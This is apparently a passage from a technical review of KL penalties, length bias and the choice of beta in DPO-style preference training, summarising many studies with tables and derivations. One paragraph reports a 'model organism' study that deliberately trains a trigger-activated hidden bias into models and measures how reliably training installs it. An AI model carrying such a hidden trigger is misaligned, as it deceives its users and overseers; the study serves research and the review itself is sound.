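| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
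| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

Wang and colleagues proposed the variant in the first row to avoid the loss of diversity associated with reverse KL. With two responses, its margin is $\beta\sinh D$ instead of $\beta D$. It reaches 2.94 at $D=4.1$, whereas ordinary DPO would need $D=29.4$ for the same margin. The preference signal therefore fades while both responses still have appreciable probability. On Anthropic HH, the variant's responses were much more diverse than DPO's, but its accuracy was almost five points lower. TDPO2 improved on DPO in both diversity and accuracy.

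GPT-4, acting as judge, also preferred TDPO2's answers to those of DPO and PPO on MT-Bench. These results are encouraging, but they do not show whether a divergence works better inside or outside the margin, because none of the baselines was DPO with a separate penalty and a tuned $\lambda$. Poor responses can also have high entropy, so entropy should be read alongside the accuracy and win rates.

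### Experiments that vary lambda

Few researchers have varied $\lambda$ while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, using a modified DPO loss with a reverse KL penalty. Their method multiplies each implicit reward by the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under a recent snapshot of the policy. It clips that ratio to between 0.85 and 1.15, which removes the incentive for large changes in one update. They trained GPT-2 on 400 pairs from Anthropic HH and evaluated it on 100.

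As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.1, accuracy stayed near 0.54 while the average KL per token fell from about 1.0 to 0.3. The two-response case predicts the fall in KL. It also predicts the flat accuracy, because a policy can rank a pair correctly with a very small margin. But with 100 test pairs the standard error on accuracy is about five percentage points, so the sweep could have missed a modest drop in accuracy. The size of the fall in KL is also uncertain, because in a separate comparison KL was 0.79 for the full method, with $\lambda$ between 0.08 and 0.1, and 0.92 without the penalty. The discussion of the sweep does not cover the margin or the loss at each $\lambda$.

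In a sweep of $\beta$ with the penalty in place, raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the margin from 0.2 to 1.6 and the KL from 0.8 to 1.2, with accuracy between 0.54 and 0.56. A larger $\beta$ therefore did not keep this policy closer to its reference. Dividing each margin by its $\beta$ gives average log-ratio gaps of 4.0 and 3.2, so the eightfold growth in the margin came entirely from multiplying by a larger $\beta$.

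When they removed the clipping but kept the KL penalty, the margin rose to about 3.7 and the KL to about 61, while accuracy fell to 0.48. They conclude that clipping is essential and the penalty optional. That may be true for their loss, which multiplies the implicit rewards by probability ratios that can become very large without clipping. Standard DPO doesn't multiply the rewards by these ratios, so the result is weak evidence about adding a KL penalty to it.

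*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an explicit KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning rather than in DPO. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it, in this case a bias that appears only after a trigger. DPO had preserved the models' knowledge of their subject better than supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers suspected that this was because DPO implicitly ties the model to the reference. They added a reverse KL term with a weight of 0.1 and searched the same grid of settings as before. The score for subject knowledge changed by +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009 for three biases, all within noise, whereas DPO had raised it by 0.09 to 0.12. The penalty did affect how reliably training installed the bias. The researchers conclude that DPO's advantage is not simply a KL effect, although they tested only one weight and few models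 passed their checks.

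## Why can a KL penalty weigh more heavily on longer responses?

The KL divergence between two models' responses adds up a difference at every token, so the penalty can be ten times as large for a response ten times as long. The DPO loss on a pair doesn't scale that way, because it starts at 0.693 for responses of any length. Plain DPO also has a length bias, but usually in the opposite direction, towards longer responses.

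### How the penalty grows

By the chain rule, reverse KL is the sum of the per-token KLs along a response, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. A per-token KL is never negative, so extra tokens can raise the total but not lower it.

Suppose the policy differs from the reference by 0.02 nats at every token. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

| Response length | Summed KL | Penalty at $\lambda=0.1$ | DPO loss at the start |
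|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1 | 0.1 | 0.693 |
| 500 tokens | 10 | 1.0 | 0.693 |

The starting policy has a total loss of 0.693 and no penalty. Since the DPO loss can't fall below zero, a policy can improve on that total only if its average divergence is below $0.693/0.1=6.93$ nats per response. This limit is 0.139 nats per token if the responses have 50 tokens, but only 0.014 if they have 500. On the 500-token responses, a policy that diverges by 0.02 nats per token has a higher total loss than the starting policy, however well it ranks the pairs.

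The preference gradient weights each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which stays below $\beta$ whatever the length of the responses. But this weight multiplies gradients that are sums over tokens, so at the start of training each token's gradient has the same weight, $\beta/2$, in long and short responses. A longer response is at a disadvantage when many of its tokens add to the penalty without helping to separate the two responses.

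A simplified model shows the difference. Both responses in a pair have $T$ tokens, and training shifts each token's log-ratio by $\delta$. For $k$ of the tokens in each response the shift widens the margin. The rest move by the same amount, because the same parameters govern them, but their effects on the margin cancel. If each token had a probability of about 0.5 under the reference, its per-token KL is roughly $\delta^2/2$. With a penalty on both responses, the margin is $2\beta k\delta$, the penalty is $\lambda T\delta^2$, and training comes to rest at

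$$\delta=\frac{\beta k}{\lambda T}\,\sigma(-2\beta k\delta)$$

With $\beta=\lambda=0.1$:

| Tokens in each response | Tokens that widen the margin | $\delta$ | Reward margin | DPO loss | KL per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.163 | 1.63 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.034 | 3.36 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

If all 500 tokens are relevant to the preference, the long pair ends with a wider margin and less divergence than the short pair. If only 50 are relevant, the margin drops to 0.40 and the policy has learned little from the pair. So the effect of a summed penalty on long responses depends on how many of their tokens are relevant to the preference.

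### Which tokens change most

In practice, a small share of the tokens seems to account for most of the KL divergence. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the KL between a DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its supervised starting point at each token position as the model responded to 1,000 instructions. The divergence was highest over the first tokens and fell sharply as the response went on.

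Qi and colleagues also cut off the ends of the responses in a preference dataset before running DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 21.5% for the starting model and 24.9% after training on full responses. It was 25.2% with the first half of each response and 24.9% with the first 40%, but only 21.1% with the first quarter. For this dataset, including the second half of each response did not improve the win rate. They consider this a weakness of current training, since people care about the whole answer.

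*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) examines the log-ratios of individual tokens after DPO on a similar Llama model. Most lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in a response was typically around −10. One token at −10 cancels 500 tokens at +0.02 each. Im and colleagues conclude that a few outliers cause much of the likelihood displacement in chosen responses.

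A constant 0.02 nats per token is therefore a simplification. If the per-token KL instead starts at 0.1 nats and halves every 50 tokens, the sum is 3.6 nats for a 50-token response and 7.3 for a 500-token one. The longer response's penalty is then twice as large, rather than ten times as large as it would be at a constant rate, but its average per token is only a fifth of the shorter one's.

Researchers disagree about how strongly to constrain the policy at the most important tokens. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives each position its own KL coefficient, and a smaller coefficient gives that token more credit and lets the policy move further there. One drawback is that the normalising sums generally no longer cancel between the two responses. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, take the opposite view. They prompt the model to judge the pair,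 observe which tokens it attends to, and penalise changes at those tokens more strictly. They argue that important tokens dominate the implicit reward and are the easiest to over-optimise. The weights add up to the length of the response, so they redistribute the penalty within a response without making it less dependent on length.

### A long chosen response and a short rejected one

Suppose the chosen response has 500 tokens and the rejected response has 50, again with a KL of 0.02 nats per token. With $\lambda=0.1$, the chosen response adds 1.0 to the loss and the rejected one adds 0.1, so 91% of the penalty comes from the chosen response. The penalty doesn't depend on the labels, so swapping them would leave the total at 1.1, but 91% of it would come from the rejected response.

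Which response is longer can still affect what the policy learns. If about 50 tokens in each response bear on the preference, changing a 500-token response also disturbs 450 other tokens, while changing a 50-token response disturbs none. When the rejected response is the shorter one, the policy can widen the margin with the least KL penalty by making that response less likely, and the chosen response may gain little probability.

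Liu and Yan (2026) report in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* that the preferred response is the longer one in 57% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, and in 58% of their TL;DR pairs. On such data, a summed penalty restrains the chosen responses somewhat more than the rejected ones.

### Is the disproportion an error?

A KL penalty can weigh more heavily on longer responses because KL divergence, by definition, adds up the differences across all tokens in a response. If the policy differs from the reference by 0.02 nats per token, a typical 50-token response sampled from the policy is about $e^1=2.7$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and a typical 500-token response is about $e^{10}=22{,}000$ times as likely. The second is a much larger change to the distribution over responses. The RLHF objective trades reward against this total, so an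 approximation of that objective should use the sum over tokens.

When the policy generates the responses itself, averaging the KL penalty over tokens would also reward padding. Suppose a 100-token response has a KL of 0.1 nats at each token, for a total of 10 nats. If the policy adds another 100 tokens to which it assigns the same probabilities as the reference, the total stays at 10 nats, but the average falls from 0.1 to 0.05 nats per token.

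Summing the per-token KL is harder to justify on dataset text, where the prefixes come from other writers and the sum is no longer the divergence between the two models' response distributions. The policy also can't change the length of dataset responses, so it can't pad them. Length only acts as a weight, and two equally clear preferences can have very different effects on the policy because one annotator happened to see longer answers. The sequential KL in token-level DPO is also a sum over dataset text, so it grows with length in the same way.

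On balance, summing the per-token KL terms suits a penalty on the policy's own samples, and some form of averaging is a reasonable default for a penalty on dataset text. The early-token results complicate the case for averaging. Averaging over a 500-token response weakens the penalty on the opening tokens, where the policy may have changed most, by the same factor as on the hundreds of later tokens, where it barely changed.

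### Averaging over a response or over a batch

Two common averages give different results. Suppose a batch contains a chosen response of 500 tokens at 0.02 nats each and a rejected response of 50 tokens at 0.08 nats each. Their sums are 10 and 4 nats.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Weight of a token in the long / short response | $\lambda$ for a penalty of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum each response, then average the two | (10 + 4) / 2 | 7 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.1 |
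| Average within each response, then average the two | (0.02 + 0.08) / 2 | 0.05 | 1/1000 and 1/100 | 14 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 14 / 550 | 0.0255 | 1/550 and 1/550 | 27.5 |

If one response is ten times as long as another, averaging the KL penalty over the tokens in each response makes the two responses count equally. But each token in the short response then counts ten times as much as one in the long response, and the policy can diverge far more in total on long text for the same penalty.

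Averaging over all response tokens in the batch weights them equally, so the long response still has ten times the influence of the short one when their per-token KL is equal. It does remove the dependence on overall scale, so $\lambda$ doesn't need to change merely because a dataset's responses are twice as long. However, a token's weight now depends on which other responses are in its batch, and it can also depend on how the batch is split across devices. If one device has 1,000 response tokens and another has 100, and the code averages the two devices' averages, each token on the second device counts ten times as much as each token on the first.

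For some penalties, a lack of normalisation has the opposite effect. Im and colleagues add a term to DPO that keeps the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses close to its value under the reference. If tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, a 50-token response is about $10^{135}$ times as likely as a 500-token one, so the combined probability would ignore the longer response altogether. They therefore replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

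$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. For consistency, this version also normalises the DPO term by length. During training on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses kept roughly their original likelihood, and the probabilities of the outlier tokens changed much less than under plain DPO.

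### Why plain DPO can favour length instead

The reward margin is also a sum over tokens, but its terms can have either sign. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02, perhaps because the policy has adapted to the style of the dataset. This carries no information about which response is better, yet at $\beta=0.1$ it changes the loss whenever the lengths differ:

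| Chosen / rejected length | Reward margin | DPO loss | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 50 | 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.029 |
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 50 / 500 | −0.9 | 1.241 | 0.071 |

If long and short responses won equally often, these effects would cancel and the loss would not favour the shift. But suppose every pair has one long and one short response, and the longer one wins 57% of the time, as in HelpSteer2. A policy that learns only length then minimises the loss at a margin of $\log(0.57/0.43)=0.28$ in favour of the longer response. At $\beta=0.1$, this mild bias in the labels multiplies the reference's odds of the longer response against the shorter one by $(0.57/0.43)^{10}\approx17$.

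Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO amplified a small length difference in the preference data. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the Anthropic HH dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the TL;DR summaries. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers.

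Their remedy is to subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the original RLHF objective. Following the derivation of DPO with the reward $r-\alpha|y|$ gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

A pair with a longer chosen response is now weighted as if the policy had already partly learned it. With $\alpha=0.01$, the value used for HH, the pair's starting weight is 0.038 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.062 if it is 50 tokens shorter. For a difference of 450 tokens, the weights are 0.001 and 0.099.

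The length term brought the average answer length much closer to that of the supervised model. At the same $\beta$ it made no significant difference to win rates, although the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues also found that, among runs with answers of similar length, those with a small $\beta$ and the length term won more often than those with $\beta=0.5$ and no length term, by almost 20% on HH and almost 15% on TL;DR.

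The better runs had a higher KL divergence from the reference model, and across all runs KL was only weakly correlated with length. This is evidence against using a stronger KL penalty to reduce verbosity. The penalty would shorten responses partly by preventing other changes, some of them useful, whereas the length term affects only length.

Responses can grow longer with each round when training alternates with collecting new preference pairs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds on a 7B model. Its responses ended up about three times as long as GPT-4's without a length-regularisation term, but stayed close to GPT-4's length when training included the term from the second round onwards. With the term, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was lower (50.3% against 57.6%), but the length-adjusted rate was higher (50.5%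 against 45.5%).

Deleting the pairs in which the longer response wins is a cruder remedy. When Liu and Yan did this on HelpSteer2, the policy's preference shifted towards shorter responses, but the average probability it gave the chosen response within a pair rose only from 0.454 to 0.489, compared with 0.566 when they kept all the pairs. On TL;DR, the same deletion left this probability below its starting value. Their method keeps the pairs but gives less weight to those with a large difference in length, and adjusts the margin during training.

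### SamPO and LD-DPO

A length term corrects for length regardless of what the tokens contribute. Other methods change how tokens contribute to the margin. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes SamPO, which uses the same number of tokens from each response. If the chosen response has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 50, SamPO picks 50 of the 500 at random and sums only their log-ratios for the chosen response. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.02, the two sums are then equal and the margin is zero. Although the title mentions KL divergence, SamPO sums log-ratios on dataset responses, which are not KL divergences, so it changes the preference term and adds no penalty.

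Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with a long chosen response get an inflated reward and contribute more to the gradient. This is only partly right, because a longer response adds more token gradients but a larger margin also lowers the pair's weight, as the table of uniform shifts shows. Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a 13B model separately on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response was longer, on 27,000 in which it was shorter, and on the full data. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 49.7.

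| Training data | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When plain DPO was trained on the pairs with shorter chosen responses, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 37.2 to 6.0. Length perfectly predicts which response was chosen in both subsets, so this drop could be due to how the pairs were selected. But SamPO avoided most of the drop on the same pairs, which suggests that the way DPO sums log-probability ratios over tokens is a cause.

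SamPO improved quality more than it reduced verbosity. The 13B model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 262 tokens before preference training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. The length-adjusted win rate was 15.0% for DPO and 17.6% for SamPO. A variant that averaged the log-ratios and rescaled them by the mean length of the pair produced shorter answers, averaging 283 tokens, but its win rate was only 14.5%. Lu and colleagues attribute this lower win rate to the loss of variation between tokens.

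*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes length-desensitised DPO (LD-DPO), which keeps every token but gives less weight to the longer response's extra tokens. If the shorter response has $l_p$ tokens, the first $l_p$ tokens of the longer response count in full and each later one has weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1$ the method is the same as DPO, and with $\alpha=0$ it ignores those later tokens. In the example with 500 and 50 tokens, $\alpha=0.5$ halves the spurious margin from 0.9 to 0.45.

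Their theoretical argument is weaker than the method. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the derivative is larger for the less probable response, which is usually the longer one. But training updates the model's parameters, so the relevant gradient is with respect to those. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and multiplying by the probability cancels the factor that made the derivatives differ. The gradients of both responses' log-probabilities therefore have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

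Liu, Bai and colleagues tested six models. The results for the two based on Llama-3-8B are typical:

| Method | Base: tokens | Base: adjusted win rate | Instruct: tokens | Instruct: adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 167 | 8.4% | 326 | 38.3% |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6% | 393 | 40.2% |
| DPO with a length term | 155 | 12.2% | 318 | 41.1% |
| SamPO | 200 | 14.6% | 368 | 40.8% |
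| LD-DPO | 144 | 16.8% | 308 | 44.0% |

LD-DPO gave the shortest answers and the highest win rates in this comparison, though the length term shortened answers about as effectively. The comparison may favour LD-DPO, because ten values of $\alpha$ were tried for it but only one for the length term, and SamPO has no such setting to tune.

### Length-normalised DPO

A simpler approach divides each log-ratio by the length of its response:

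$$m_{\text{norm}}=\beta\left(\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

A uniform shift again gives a margin of zero. However, $\beta$ now has a different effect, because each token gets a push of $\beta\,\sigma(-m_{\text{norm}})/|y|$. For 100-token responses, $\beta$ must be 10 to match the initial push of ordinary DPO at $\beta=0.1$. Each token in a 50-token response then gets ten times the push of a token in a 500-token response.

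Normalising the reward by length breaks the link between the implicit reward and the KL-penalised objective. If a 500-token response and a 50-token response both have log-ratios of 0.02 per token, they get the same normalised reward, although the first has become 22,000 times as likely and the second 2.7 times. Normalisation also discounts length that people value, such as the extra steps in a complete explanation.

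*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (Malladi, 2024) describes a case where dividing by length is worthwhile. If a language model labels the pairs and its reward is a response's quality multiplied by its length, dividing by length recovers the quality. Training then maximises the average reward per token instead of the total. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and doesn't offer it as a general rule. It doesn't apply if the labels come from people who have good reasons to prefer longer answers.

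Results for length-normalised DPO are mixed. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly documented models, reports that it was the only DPO variant tried that beat the starting checkpoint overall. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the documentation for Ai2's training code, lists it as the default loss. In *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), the starting Llama model had an average score of 42.6, compared with 46.2 with DPO and 47.3 with the normalised version, and the largest gains were in mathematics and coding. But *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a normalised loss without a reference model, found no consistent benefit from adding normalisation to DPO. Only one of the settings it tried improved significantly, and the training data in that setting had a strong length bias.

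Combining length-normalised DPO with a summed KL penalty would make the penalty weigh even more heavily on longer responses. In a 500-token response, normalisation divides each token's contribution to the reward margin by 500, while the penalty on each token keeps its full weight $\lambda$. Averaging the penalty over the tokens in each response divides it by the same length.

### The truncation shortcut

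Normalisation may also introduce its own length bias. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) observe that language models' predictions become more certain as a text goes on. On UltraFeedback, the average negative log-probability per token fell with length for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Under a loss like SimPO's, which scores a response by its average log-probability, a shorter version of a rejected response would tend to score lower. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model can therefore reduce the loss by ending poor responses early, without learning why they are poor.

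They call this the URSLA shortcut, after their conjecture that uncertainty decreases with length. It is not obvious how the conjecture would lead to this behaviour when the data are fixed, because the loss never scores a shortened copy of a rejected response. The link is more plausible when the policy generates new responses between rounds. However, Lu and colleagues did see extremely short answers with SimPO on fixed data. On HH, its answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, and some were a single word.

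REFA's remedy acts on the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish a response. The loss adds the probability of that token at the end of each response, multiplied by how many tokens shorter the response is than the longest one for the same prompt. Raising the weight of this term made Mistral-7B's answers longer, and a moderate weight gave the best win rates.

The shortcut should be weaker in length-normalised DPO, which scores a response by its average log-ratio. Both the policy and the reference model become more certain as a text goes on, so much of the trend cancels in the ratio. Gupta and colleagues state their result for methods without a reference model, and their experiments don't test whether it also holds for DPO with a reference model.

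## How strong should the pull towards the reference be?

No single strength works for every model. In one sweep of $\beta$, two 7B models did best at 0.01 and 0.02, well below the common choice of 0.1. Lowering $\beta$ further to 0.005 undid almost half the gain for one model and made the other degenerate. Nearly all such experiments vary $\beta$, which also sets how hard the loss pushes on each pair, so their best values can't be used for $\lambda$.

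### Sweeping beta

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran the sweep in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, and used each starting checkpoint as the reference for the model trained from it. They trained for three passes over UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last two columns give the share of validation pairs in which the policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one.

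| $\beta$ | Mistral: score | Tulu: score | Mistral: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4% | 68.0% |

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, give standard deviations of about 0.8 for scores in this range, so Mistral's results at 0.02 and 0.01 are effectively tied. The fall from 16.25 to 12.36 is too large to dismiss as noise. Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5B model, which scored 4.82 before DPO and 5.89 at its best, again at $\beta=0.02$. Its scores at other values of $\beta$ rose and fell between 4.75 and 5.52 until the model degenerated at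 0.001, so that peak is much less certain.

The ranking columns need some explanation, because both models started below 50%. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference. The reward margin is $m=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so

$$\Delta_\theta=\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{m}{\beta}$$

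If the reference makes the rejected response $e^{20}$ times as likely as the chosen one, then $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-20$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward margin of 1 gives $\Delta_\theta=-10$, so the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. With $\beta=0.01$, the same margin gives $\Delta_\theta=80$, so the policy ranks it correctly. The implicit reward ranked between 72% and 78% of pairs correctly at every $\beta$ in the sweep, but the policy itself ranked those pairs correctly only when $\beta$ was small.

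Ranking more pairs correctly did not guarantee better responses. The share of correctly ranked pairs was highest at a penalty strength of 0.005, where Mistral's score had dropped and Tulu had degenerated.

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. For every token in the vocabulary, they averaged the log-ratio over its occurrences in the validation responses. Most tokens had become less likely, and a small share had changed enormously, a share that grew as $\beta$ fell. An average log-ratio of −10 means a token is about 22,000 times less likely than before, and a constraint on whole responses does little to prevent such changes.

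Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability, and it lost more at smaller $\beta$. A model that is less likely to produce this token writes longer answers. Mistral's outputs at $\beta=0.01$ were 75% longer on average than before DPO, and smaller values of $\beta$ generally led to longer outputs, as Park and colleagues also found.

### Quality against KL

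Since $\beta$ alone doesn't determine how far a run moves from the reference, it helps to plot quality against KL. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) did this for DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

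For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation, a term from RLHF, where a policy that optimises an imperfect reward model for too long gets worse by human standards. DPO has no separate reward model, yet the curve has the same shape. The same rise and fall also appeared within single runs. With a small $\beta$, most 6.9B runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then lost quality while KL kept growing.

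The 1B model reached much higher KL than the larger models at the same settings and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more resistant to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same $\beta$, which fits Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument for a bounded target.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula that earlier work had used for RLHF:

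$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the win rate stands in for $R$. $R$ peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where its derivative is zero. If $R$ is the gain over the starting model, a policy at distance $xd^*$ keeps a fraction $x(1-\log x)$ of the peak gain. That fraction is 85% at a quarter of the best KL ($x=0.5$), 61% at four times the best KL ($x=2$), and zero at about 7.4 times the best KL.

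A parabola in $d$ fits about as well. With the same peak and starting point, it would keep 75% of the gain at a quarter of the best KL and none at four times the best, so the fit doesn't establish how steep the decline is. Under either curve, overshooting the best KL loses more of the gain than stopping short by the same factor. The sweep on the 7B models is consistent with this. Mistral lost 0.2 points and Tulu 0.5 when $\beta$ was one step above its best value, but they lost 3.9 and 2.6 when it was one step below. A larger $\beta$ is therefore safer when the best value is uncertain.

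A strong pull towards the reference does not solve every problem. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of sampled responses on response length, and found that length explained more of the variation in the runs that had moved least from the reference. They suggest that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest features of the data first. Adding Park and colleagues' length term did not remove the hump.

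They also plotted win rates against the fall in the implicit reward of preferred responses. That curve has the same hump, so some loss of probability on preferred responses accompanied improvement. This is expected if supervised training has taught the reference to write like the preferred responses, because the average log-ratio on those responses is then roughly the negative of the forward KL, and it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. Likelihood displacement alone therefore doesn't prove that $\beta$ is too small. Neither the training loss nor ranking accuracy predicted win rates well, so choosing $\beta$ requires generating responses at several values and judging them.

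### When the reference prefers the rejected response

A reference most clearly holds back learning on pairs where it prefers the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this problem premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient depends on how far the policy has improved on the reference, so the weight can become small while the policy still prefers the rejected response.

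In their example, $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$. The margin is 2, so the factor $\sigma(-m)$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119, although the rejected response is still $e$ times as likely as the chosen one. A $\beta$ of 1 is unusually large for DPO, but whole responses have larger log-probability differences than single tokens, so a smaller $\beta$ can give the same margin. With $\beta=0.1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-30$ and $\Delta_\theta=-10$, the margin is also 2 and the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one.

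Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, ignores the reference on such pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big)\Big]$$

(They abbreviate it to HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' hybrid method, which adds a KL penalty.) When the reference gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, the loss is the same as DPO's. Otherwise the loss treats the reference as neutral, and the factor in the example is 0.731 instead of 0.119.

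The cleanest test compared DPO and Hybrid-DPO on a Llama-3-8B model with the same settings. Hybrid-DPO raised the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its responses beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. Training time barely changed.

The headline results are larger, but the full recipe behind them also uses a better reference and a fixed extra margin of 10. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 34.7% on this model, compared with 24.3% for DPO. Averaged over four scores from two Llama models, the full recipe beat DPO by 8.9 points and Hybrid-DPO without the two additions by 4.2, so the change to the loss accounts for a little over half of the improvement.

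Hybrid-DPO may also favour longer responses. Log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so the reference nearly always assigns a lower probability to a much longer response, whatever its quality. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a pair with a chosen response of 500 tokens and a rejected one of 50 has $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-312$. At $\beta=0.01$, Hybrid-DPO starts this pair at 0.958 instead of 0.5, but leaves a pair with the lengths reversed at 0.5. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the full recipe raised the raw win rate from 31.4% to 47.9% but the length-adjusted win rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%, as one would expect if the answers had become longer.

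Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that a label is wrong and the reference ranks the pair correctly, in which case their loss pushes the model hard towards the mistake.

### A stronger reference

If the reference is the obstacle, a better one might help. Liu and colleagues started from the same two models but measured log-ratios against stronger ones.

| Starting model | Itself | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
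|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (7.57) | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B (8.50) | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each entry is the best score across the values of $\beta$ they tried, with the score before DPO in brackets. The Mistral reference helped the Mistral model by four points, but it left Tulu worse than before any preference training, and Tulu degenerated with it at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or below. They suggest that the reference has to resemble the model in training. Mistral-7B shares a base model with the reference that helped it. Tulu comes from the Llama family and scored 0.7 points higher with the Llama 3 reference than with itself as the reference, though that gain is within the noise. Tulu and Llama 3 split text into tokens differently, so a shared vocabulary was evidently not essential.

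The best $\beta$ in the two successful cases was 1.0, 100 times the earlier value for Mistral and 50 times for Tulu. The pair weights may explain this. With a separate reference, the margins are not zero at the start. At $\beta=1$, a pair's initial weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.993 if the stronger reference model favours the chosen response by 5 nats more than the policy does, and 0.007 if it favours it by 5 nats less. The reference then works as a filter on the training data. At $\beta=0.01$ the weights are 0.512 and 0.488, so the filter has almost no effect.

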